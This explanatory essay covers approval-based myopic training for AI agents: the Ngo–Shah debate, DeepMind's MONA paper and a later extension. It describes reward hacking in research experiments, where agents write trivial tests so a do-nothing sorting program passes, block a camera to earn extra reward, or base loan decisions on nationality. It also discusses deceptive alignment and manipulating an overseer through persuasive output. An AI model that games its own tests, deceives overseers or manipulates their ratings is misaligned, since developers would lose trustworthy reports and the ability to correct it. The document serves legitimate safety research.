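Arthur's performance is limited by his own ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh would consider good, even if an agent rewarded for winning would learn better ones. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes in the setup to do less harm than they would with an agent that pursues a goal. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly too, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since a correction would keep it from reaching that goal.

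When the overseer knows more than the agent, the ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give 0.999 for waiting at a safe bridge, because a needless delay does little harm, Arthur waits. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 and 0 reproduces a policy when the agent can tell which action the policy would take, but here Arthur can't tell which action Hugh would take.

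### Converting approval into a reward

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued in 2020 that training agents this way gives up a great deal for no clear benefit. He considers a myopic agent whose reward is an approval M(s,a), which the overseer gives for action a in state s without waiting to see what follows. For every such approval, he shows, there is a reward that leads a far-sighted agent to the same choices:

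R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ × the largest M(s′,a′) over all actions a′.

If the episode ends after action a, the last term is zero. To check the claim, put this reward into the recursion for Q*, and suppose that M is the action value in the next state:

R(s,a,s′) + γ × the largest M(s′,a′) = M(s,a).

The two terms with γ cancel, so M satisfies the recursion. If approvals are bounded and γ is below 1, the recursion has only one solution, so M is the far-sighted agent's action value. The same is true at γ = 1 if every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

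In the maze with four junctions, every episode ends after at most four steps. Let γ be 1 and let the overseer's approval be exactly Q*.

| Choice | Approval M | Largest M at the next junction | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct turn at junctions 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct turn at junction 4 | 1 | none, the episode ends | 1 |
| Wrong turn at any junction | 0.3 | none, the episode ends | 0.3 |

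The last column is the maze's original outcome reward. The conversion has removed all the foresight the overseer put into the approvals, so the far-sighted agent has to work it out again.

The converted reward also preserves the overseer's errors. Suppose the overseer wrongly thinks the correct turn at the second junction is worth only 0.2. The converted reward for that turn is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and continuing to the goal brings the total to −0.8 + 0 + 1 = 0.2. The far-sighted agent therefore takes the wrong turn for 0.3, as the myopic agent does. With the original outcome reward, the far-sighted agent would have continued to the goal.

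The conversion is closely related to reward shaping. Subtracting the highest approval in each state from every approval in that state gives an advantage, and Ngo's reward differs from this advantage only by a potential-based shaping term. A designer could therefore use the advantage as the reward, which leads to the same choices at any discount factor. Both versions require finding the highest approval in a state, which Ngo concedes is hard when there are too many actions to check. For a language model that can write any answer, the conversion is defined mathematically, but no program can carry it out exactly.

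Alex Turner, who studies why optimal agents tend to seek power, objected that the equivalence has little bearing on safety. By Ngo's formula, an agent that gives every action in every state a random score and always takes the highest-scoring action is optimal for some reward. If that were a sign of danger, this random agent would be dangerous too. According to Turner, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, but most policies don't seek power, even though every policy is optimal for some reward. He also noted that the conversion fails if the reward can depend only on states, because such a reward can't favor one of two actions that lead to the same state.

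According to Ngo, the equivalence can also fail if the agent can interfere with its own training. If some action lets the agent raise the feedback it receives at later steps, a far-sighted agent learns to seek out those steps, while a myopic agent gains nothing from later feedback. Ngo doubts that this matters in practice. Even basic precautions make the training program difficult to change, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident and then learn from the result. An agent that manages it probably intended to, and he wants researchers to prevent that intention from forming.

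### Who predicts the consequences

Ngo's main objection is that training on approval requires more work from the overseer. A Go program can learn from a reward for winning, which takes a few lines of code to write. To train it on approval, somebody would have had to understand the merits of each move beforehand, and Ngo thinks the program that beat the best human players would then have arrived years or decades later. An overseer who rewards outcomes can judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it.

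Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who answered Ngo, agreed that this is a serious handicap whenever people can specify the reward correctly. But he argued that nobody can wait for the outcome of a plan that takes a century, so someone has to predict it. In ordinary training, the agent makes that prediction and acts on it, and people don't yet have a good way to ensure it chooses what they would consider good. In training on approval, the overseer makes the prediction instead. Ngo partly agrees, since he also expects that agents with plans lasting years will need feedback based on predictions.

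Ngo doesn't accept that the overseer's predictions are safer. Many goals are easier to reach with more resources and more control over other people, so an agent with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to seek power. An agent might, for example, earn a reward for every berry it collects. If an overseer instead approves of actions in proportion to the berries they will lead to, the overseer will approve of gaining power too, because power leads to berries. Ngo writes that most approval functions may be harmless, but that this doesn't help if the harmless ones don't describe the behaviour people want from a capable agent.

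Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. This reply assumes that the overseer recognizes the attempt and cares about things other than berries. If the overseer counts only berries, their approval is the original reward in a different form, as the conversion proves.

A subtler problem is manipulation. Ngo imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, each of which the overseer rates before seeing the next. The agent plans a novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in that prediction, and is swayed enough to rate the paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate the overseer, even though no paragraph was rewarded for its actual effects. Ngo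 argues that if the overseer can't predict the book in enough detail to be swayed, the prediction is also too vague to train a competent agent. An overseer who rates the construction of a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need, and Ngo thinks engineering requires more precision than persuasion.

This argument depends on how the overseer arrives at a rating. An experienced editor can often tell that an opening paragraph is promising without imagining the whole book, and a chess coach can approve a move because it protects the king. For the rocket, the overseer could first approve a drawing and then rate each bolt by whether it fits the drawing. But the overseer still has to rate the drawing, and an agent could make that persuasive too.

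### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah's central claim is that small errors in a reward can give an agent a reason to cause a catastrophe, while small errors in approval probably can't. The claim covers only the behaviour that training rewards, not the aims an agent may develop internally.

If "small" refers to the size of the numbers, the claim is false in general. If the reward is wrong by at most ε at every step, the return of any policy is wrong by at most ε/(1−γ), so a far-sighted agent that picks the policy with the highest apparent return loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The same bound applies to a myopic agent trained on an approval that is meant to equal Q* and is wrong by at most ε, by the same reasoning as for an inaccurate heuristic. Keeping the error below ε may even be harder for approval, because action values can cover a range up to 1/(1−γ) times as wide as the rewards they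 sum.

Shah's claim is better understood as a claim about the mistakes people make. An engineer who writes a reward for berries and forgets to penalize theft has made a small mistake, but the reward for a stolen berry is then too high by the full penalty the theft should have carried. A far-sighted agent can learn to take many steps to reach a reward that is wrong in this way.

Turner writes that approval might be different because many almost independent judgements would all have to favor a dangerous policy, and he was not convinced that this was likely. For example, if a reward program mistakenly gives 5 for pressing a switch that takes five steps to reach and press, the first step is worth about 4.8 at γ = 0.99. That is far more than a goal worth 1, so the agent goes to the switch. A myopic agent goes there only if the overseer also prefers each of the four earlier steps to the alternatives.

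Ngo replied that the judgements are not independent, since the overseer bases all of them on the same idea of where the actions lead. If, for example, the overseer independently misjudges each of the five steps with a probability of one in ten, all five mistakes occur together once in 100,000 cases. If they all follow from the false belief that pressing the switch is useful, which the overseer holds with a probability of one in ten, they occur together once in ten cases. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how overseers form their ratings. Neither side cited an experiment that compared the two kinds of training on this point, though *MONA* (2025) later reported one.

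Shah also argues that people are better at judging actions than at writing rewards. He says OpenAI's racing boat would not have driven in circles under approval training, because a person watching it would have disapproved. He admits that a person who gave the reward while watching would probably have prevented it too. The comparison therefore mixes two changes, from an automatic reward to an attentive person and from rewards to approvals. Ngo holds that only the first matters. He argues that an overseer could notice anything during ordinary training that they can notice during myopic training, so myopia is at most a way of forcing people to pay attention. The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues support his view, because continued annotation protected far-sighted agents too.

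Shah cites the research on COACH for his view of how people give feedback. Knox and Stone's first experiment with the frog also favors myopic agents. But the trainers in both cases already knew what the agent should do. Ngo makes this objection himself and expects approval to work far less well for an agent that has to find strategies its overseer doesn't know. TAMER's limited success at Tetris fits that expectation.

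The two also disagree about how people judge actions. Ngo thinks people naturally consider outcomes and how good they are. Shah thinks they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when a situation is new. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and Shah doubts that they decide this by predicting and comparing the results. If he is right, an overseer's approval can contain information that no forecast of outcomes would supply, and it would be less easily swayed by such forecasts.

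### Waiting for the reply to an email

Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. Under approval training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the overseer can give a reward of 0 and reward the agent later if the reply shows that the email worked. The learning algorithm then credits the email for that reward, even though the overseer never went back to rate it.

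Shah saw no reason why approval must come immediately. The overseer could wait until the episode is over, look at what happened, and then rate each action separately. Most deep reinforcement learning programs already wait until an episode ends before they use its rewards. His comparison gives the overseer the same information in both kinds of training. Ngo revised his essay in response and called this arrangement semi-myopia. The learning algorithm still has a discount factor of 0, but each rating takes into account what actually happened after the action.

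| Feedback | What the overseer has seen | What connects the email to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval, γ = 0 | the email | the overseer's prediction |
| Semi-myopia, γ = 0 | the email and the reply | the overseer's hindsight |
| Later reward, γ near 1 | the email and the reply | the learning algorithm |

Semi-myopia removes much of the handicap, but according to Ngo it brings back the danger that myopia was supposed to remove. If a series of actions deceives the overseer into thinking the final state is wonderful, an overseer who looks back from that state will approve of every action that led to it. Training will then strengthen them all, as it would if the last action had earned a large reward and the algorithm had passed the credit back. In the extreme case, the overseer rates each action by the sum of the rewards that followed it, and the agent learns from the same numbers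 as a far-sighted agent with γ = 1, whatever its nominal discount factor.

Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't let N actions pass before rating them. The waiting time is therefore a setting to choose, much like the discount factor. A longer wait gives the overseer more evidence about an action, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to shape that evidence. This tradeoff is steeper for some tasks than for others. If a reply to an email arrives within minutes and a scheme to win the overseer's trust takes much longer, a short wait would give most of the benefit at little risk.

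### Where a better overseer would come from

Shah acknowledges that much of his case requires an overseer more capable than the agent. If developers want an agent that surpasses its overseer, they have to hope that it generalizes well from the feedback it gets, and he doesn't expect myopic training to help much with that.

Christiano's plan was to improve agent and overseer together, beginning with a simple agent and a human overseer. In iterated amplification, one method for doing this, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and has copies of the current agent answer them. Together they form an overseer more capable than a single agent, and this overseer trains the next version. In debate, another method, two agents argue opposite sides before a human judge. Shah regards the judge and one debater as the overseer of the other debater. These combined overseers are too slow to use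 for every decision, so it still makes sense to train a fast agent on their ratings. That agent could surpass any human and find strategies nobody had thought of, while remaining less capable than its overseer.

Ngo considers amplification an important line of research, but he sees no reason why its overseer should produce approvals instead of rewards. An overseer that could correct its earlier ratings after seeing the results would be more accurate, or could spend less effort on each rating, and he expects the ratings to take by far the most resources of any part of amplification. He had also been assuming a more intelligent overseer, so agreeing with Shah on that assumption didn't end the dispute. Ngo concluded that the answer depends on what happens inside amplification, which neither of them could settle. He does grant Shah a narrower point in his essay, that myopic training would perform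 better if the overseer already has an approval for every action, because converting those approvals into rewards only makes the agent redo the overseer's work.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Ngo and Shah agree that an agent trained with γ = 0 may still learn to plan far ahead, because planning helps it work out which actions will earn the most approval. Christiano had seen this problem in his own proposal, since Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings. He hoped to base those internal steps on approval too, so that Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Turner realized during the discussion that he had been defending short-sighted thinking while Ngo was criticizing short-sighted training.

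Evan Hubinger cares mainly about the thinking. He hopes it would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only to protect aims that it wants to pursue later. He listed three conflicting uses of "myopic training":

- The discount factor is 0.
- The discount factor is 0 and the training also gives the agent no incentive to cooperate with its own past or future versions.
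- No human looks at the system's output when the program evaluates it.

The third covers a method that Hubinger favors, imitative amplification. The overseer writes its own answer to a question, and the program measures how much the agent's answer differs from it. The agent gains nothing by including propaganda in its answer, because the overseer never judges the effects of that answer. Ngo conceded that his argument about manipulation doesn't apply here, though he doubts the method can compete with others. The overseer's own answers can still be harmful, and the agent would learn to copy them.

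Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, thought that Hubinger's usage made the word "myopic" almost useless, because training a myopic agent to imitate a far-sighted one at every step would make it as far-sighted as the original. Hubinger replied that the two may still differ internally. If the original has an odd habit, an imitator copies it, while an agent that pursues the original's goal drops it. He was then asked what in the training would favor an agent that tries to resemble its overseer over one that adopts the overseer's goal, since both give the same answers when the imitation is good.

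Demski started from Shah's claim about errors and proposed calling training myopic only if small errors in the feedback can't grow into large errors in the outcome. By this standard, random mistakes in an overseer's separate answers would be tolerable, but not a single wrong conclusion about what people value that then affects many other answers. He didn't know how to turn this into a definition. A discount factor of 0 is clearly not enough to meet the standard, because it determines how the algorithm passes credit between steps but not whether the overseer's mistakes have a common cause.

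## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Five years after this dispute, Shah and a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar tested training on approval. Their paper, *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), describes a method and compares it with far-sighted training.

Farquhar's team wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Developers usually correct the reward after they notice such behaviour, but this fails if they can't tell that anything is wrong. The team distinguishes between two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, a bad strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, each of which is necessary but not enough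 alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later profit from the false reading. MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step reward hacking.

### The objective

In each state s, the agent learns to take the action a with the highest value of

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a).

Here r_I is the task's own reward for the step, and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count, so the agent's discount factor is 0.

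At λ = 0, Cheng and colleagues' agent also maximizes the immediate reward plus an estimate of future value, but the estimate comes from a heuristic instead of the overseer's forecast. Farquhar's team does not raise the discount factor later in training, because learning from longer-term rewards would correct the overseer's errors but could also lead the agent to discover reward hacks.

As with an exact heuristic, exact approval makes the myopic agent behave optimally. The paper also proves a result for less capable overseers. If the approval is the return the overseer would expect after taking over from the agent, the agent does at least as well as the overseer, measured by the task's reward.

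In the maze with four junctions and a task discount of 1, an overseer might turn off for 0.3 at either of the first two junctions but go on correctly from the third. At the second junction, the agent compares 0.3 for turning off with an approval of 1 for reaching the third, so it goes on where the overseer would have turned off. At the first junction, it is indifferent because the overseer expects to collect only 0.3 at the second. The agent improves on the overseer's policy by looking one step ahead, whereas an agent that imitated the overseer would not improve on it.

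The overseer can think for a long time, commission research or ask the agent to explain its plan, although an explanation gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. This rules out semi-myopia and process reward models that score a step by the results of attempts to finish the solution.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

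Theorem 3.1 of the paper uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to state what this rule achieves. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more reward by setting that variable directly. In the diagram, this incentive exists when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts in training that action.

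For a MONA agent, such paths run only through the state the action produces, to the reward and approval for that step. The agent therefore has an incentive to control that state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. A far-sighted agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode.

A MONA agent therefore gains nothing from disabling a sensor now to raise its reward ten steps later, but it does gain from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. If the overseer waits to see a later state before rating the action, the diagram needs another arrow from that state to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control that state.

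The theorem describes which behavior training rewards, but it does not guarantee how the agent will behave. Each step towards a reward hack might happen to look good to the overseer, and the agent would then learn the whole sequence. An agent might also have acquired long-term aims elsewhere in its training, as Ngo warned.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on short programming problems. It represents a situation in which developers have to rely on the agent to help evaluate its own work. Each episode had two steps:

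1. The model wrote ten tests for a problem, each giving an input and the correct output. A second language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct. Its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the whole problem.
2. The model wrote a program and earned the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method. Because Gemini already programmed well, the team prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that far-sighted training also credited the tests with the reward for the program.

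Suppose the second model gives varied tests a score of 0.9 and ten copies of an easy test a score of 0.8. The agent's program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the easy ones. If we ignore the length penalty, a far-sighted agent earns 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 with the varied tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with the easy ones. When a myopic agent writes tests, it compares only 0.09 with 0.08 and chooses the varied ones.

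The far-sighted agents learned to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, one of them was given a problem about sorting a list. It wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. For the same problem, a MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The far-sighted agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on separate tests that the agents had not written.

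In June 2025, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, why a MONA agent doesn't write easy tests too, since an easy test can be correct. If both kinds of test received 0.9 in the example above, the myopic agent would have no reason to prefer the varied ones. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores, even though nobody had told it to. The team had not run the experiment with a score for correctness alone, but he would still expect MONA to work in that case, because nothing in the training would push the model away from its initial habit of writing reasonable tests.

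MONA therefore removes the reward for preparing a hack but does not by itself penalize the preparation. The agent avoids preparing a hack only if doing so gets at least slightly lower approval, or if the agent has no tendency to do it anyway. Lindner considers slightly lower approval realistic because such preparations usually look odd to a person who doesn't understand their purpose.

The model could still hack the reward within a single step in this task. It sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, since such programs are long. Lindner said it happened more often with far-sighted training, but MONA is not designed to prevent it.

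In a second two-step task, the agent had to review loan applications without regard to nationality. Far-sighted training produced decisions that depended on nationality despite a monitor, while MONA did not. Another experiment used a series of auctions in which two agents could gain by coordinating their bids. The far-sighted agents explored this coordination but never settled on it, so MONA had no reward hacking to prevent.

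### The camera and the boxes

The team studied longer tasks in a simulated four-by-four grid, based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in a corner. A camera looks along the row that contains the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

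The designers want one box in the hole. But if the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the episode doesn't end when a box goes in, and the agent can push both in. The second box adds 1 to its return, while the extra moves subtract less than 0.5 because the episode is short. For a far-sighted agent, blocking the camera is the best policy whenever there is enough time to do it.

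To simulate an overseer, the team computed a policy that pushes in one box as quickly as possible, using a correct reward that the agent never received. The approval for a move was the expected return from following this policy afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because it takes time and the policy would still push in only one box.

The team trained neural networks on this task ten times with each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from DeepMind's released data. With far-sighted training, the agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, they never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

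MONA might have avoided the hack only because the approval led the agent to other behaviour before it discovered the hack. To check this, Farquhar's team started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the blocking in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. Myopic training can therefore remove a multi-step hack that the agent already knows, at least when the approval is exact.

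### How much the overseer must know

Exact approval is unrealistic because it requires an overseer who knows the value of every position. The team therefore added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps the agent looked ahead. They computed the agents' choices exactly instead of training neural networks. With a horizon of M steps, the agent adds up the task's rewards over those steps and counts the approval once, at the end. M = 1 is MONA, and M = 50 is far-sighted training.

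The approval must count only once, or the agent could gain by lingering in a promising position, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example.

With exact approval, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera. It did this first from the starting positions where the hack increased the reward soonest, and eventually from every starting position.

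Errors in the approval made the most myopic agents incompetent. Each move towards the goal saves 0.01, so on most squares the approvals for a good move and a wasted one differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. The team tested errors with a standard deviation as large as 0.9, which hide such a small difference. An agent with a longer horizon can still succeed because its own calculation includes the reward of 1 for pushing in a box, which outweighs many of the errors.

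Even when the overseer made large errors, some horizons led to good performance without reward hacking. Lindner told Filan that a workable range might be about five to 15 steps, and that the errors had done much less harm than he had expected. Larger errors narrow this range by raising the shortest horizon at which the agent can do the task. They hardly change the horizon at which hacking begins, which depends on how many steps the hack takes to increase the reward.

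The agent tolerates errors in these cases because it regains some foresight. Theorem 3.1 covers only the agent that looks one step ahead. With a longer horizon, an agent has an incentive to control the states and rewards within it, and a developer has to choose the horizon without knowing how long the shortest hack is. One experiment tested the effect of the horizon with four partly transparent boxes, of which the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further it could look ahead without hacking the reward.

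A very poor approval can be worse than none. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than an agent with a very noisy approval. Random errors in the approval can make a step towards the hack look attractive, while an approval of zero everywhere favours no step.

The errors in this experiment were independent of one another, so they resemble the separate judgements Turner had in mind rather than the shared false belief Ngo described. Lindner acknowledged that random errors are fairly harmless, because an agent seldom finds a subtle reward hack by chance. He considers it an open question whether people make systematic errors that happen to reward the preparations for a hack, though he doesn't expect them to. He thinks a slightly longer horizon could compensate for other consistent mistakes.

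In the test-writing task, the approval was incomplete rather than noisy. It covered whether the tests were correct and ignored most of what makes tests useful, but the agents still improved. However, the task needed little foresight, because correct tests are nearly always a good start and the second step had its own reward.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who is unsure how useful an action will be could try it out. In the loan-review task, Farquhar's team replaced the approval with the result of such a trial. After the agent's first step, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the first step. The agent's own later reward still had no effect on the first step.

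Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent learned to take first steps that led the frozen model to make high-reward decisions, and these decisions again depended on nationality. Although the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later step, it still could by influencing the frozen model.

The approval in the grid also came from the expected return of a fixed policy, but the agent could not exploit it because that policy pushes in a single box wherever the agent leaves it, and so never completes the hack. The frozen model in the loan task could complete a hack without anybody intending it. When approval comes from letting someone else finish the task, its safety therefore depends on whether the agent can lead them into completing the hack.

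The paper lists six ways to form an approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | misses actions whose use the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | the forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
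| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | the agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | prevents only hacks that rely on something the simulator lacks |
| Waits for the real result and calculates as ordinary training would | identical to ordinary training |

The team expects the second way to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised. A more accurate forecast by the overseer is not always safer. Filan pointed out that an overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward gives no approval for it, and an overseer who foresees both the reward and the bad means of getting it disapproves. The dangerous overseer correctly predicts the high reward but not the bad means.

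Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up another program or a company to pursue some target. The overseer can predict that the target will be met but can't follow how, and so approves. Lindner agreed that the approval then reflects the outcome, and that the team had no general solution. He thought this failure was unlikely when a person imagines the consequences, because that person would have to predict the results well but overlook how they come about. But he agreed that a prediction market could fail this way, because a few traders might understand the hack and bet on the reward.

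Hindsight can also help. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of a chatbot's answer so that they don't reward flattery, a single-step hack. This makes the feedback depend on outcomes. Farquhar's team discusses the proposal but argues that for future systems more capable than people, it is safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer AI assistance.

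### Cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so giving up such moves brings no benefit. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a good new strategy or one that exploits an error in the reward.

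Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated what is lost by using MONA. Lee and the commentators hadn't expected the move, but they took it seriously once they saw it, so a strong player might have approved of it. Filan described other moves, mainly in the opening, whose merit becomes clear only after about ten further moves in a game of around 200. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's position estimates and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea. He expects MONA to allow agents well above human level, though less capable than those that far-sighted training with a correct reward might produce. He often recognizes good research proposals that he would not have thought of himself.

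The approvals also cost money. Myopic training needs somewhat less computation, but Lindner expected careful forecasts to cost more than this would save. However, the team found that rewarding good first steps helped agents explore, because they then continued from better positions.

Another way to limit the drawback is to choose how much the agent does before the overseer rates it. In Lindner's example, an agent would normally work on a research task for a day before someone evaluates the result. With MONA, it might work for an hour before the overseer judges whether the approach is promising. His rule is to choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people can't undo. Longer steps let the agent discover more but leave more room for single-step hacks. According to the paper, the safe length for systems far more capable than people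 may be very short and hard to determine.

Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable, but the paper gives a counterexample. One path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other has −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path, which totals 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, which totals −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path. Because of cases like this, the team could not prove in general that a longer horizon brings more reward, or that a shorter one is safer.

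Farquhar's team advised developers of the systems of the time to watch for reward hacking and correct it rather than use MONA, since they could probably still detect the hacking before it did great harm. The team made an exception for safety requirements where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and no monitor was reliable enough. Lindner also noted that preference training for chatbots is already close to MONA because it rates each answer separately.

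### Follow-up work

Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see tests in realistic settings. The team had begun with more complex programming tasks, but the language models of the time explored too few sensible strategies for multi-step training to work. He thought such experiments had since become much easier.

The only published replication or extension so far appears to be a paper by Heath, an independent researcher, which uses the same camera-and-boxes setup. Heath confirmed the contrast between the two methods from DeepMind's stored results, without repeating the full training runs. He then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One small statistical model predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

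In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. He ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to hack the reward, so the absence of hacking is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

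Heath's design also gives the overseer information that MONA is supposed to work without. To learn the probability of hacking, the second model needs examples already identified as hacking, but Farquhar's team wanted a method for cases where nobody can identify hacking. A closer test would train the approval only on people's forecasts of usefulness and run for the full million steps. Apart from the DeepMind team's inconclusive multi-turn auctions, no published study appears to have tested MONA on language tasks of more than two steps. None appears to have used a model newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash.
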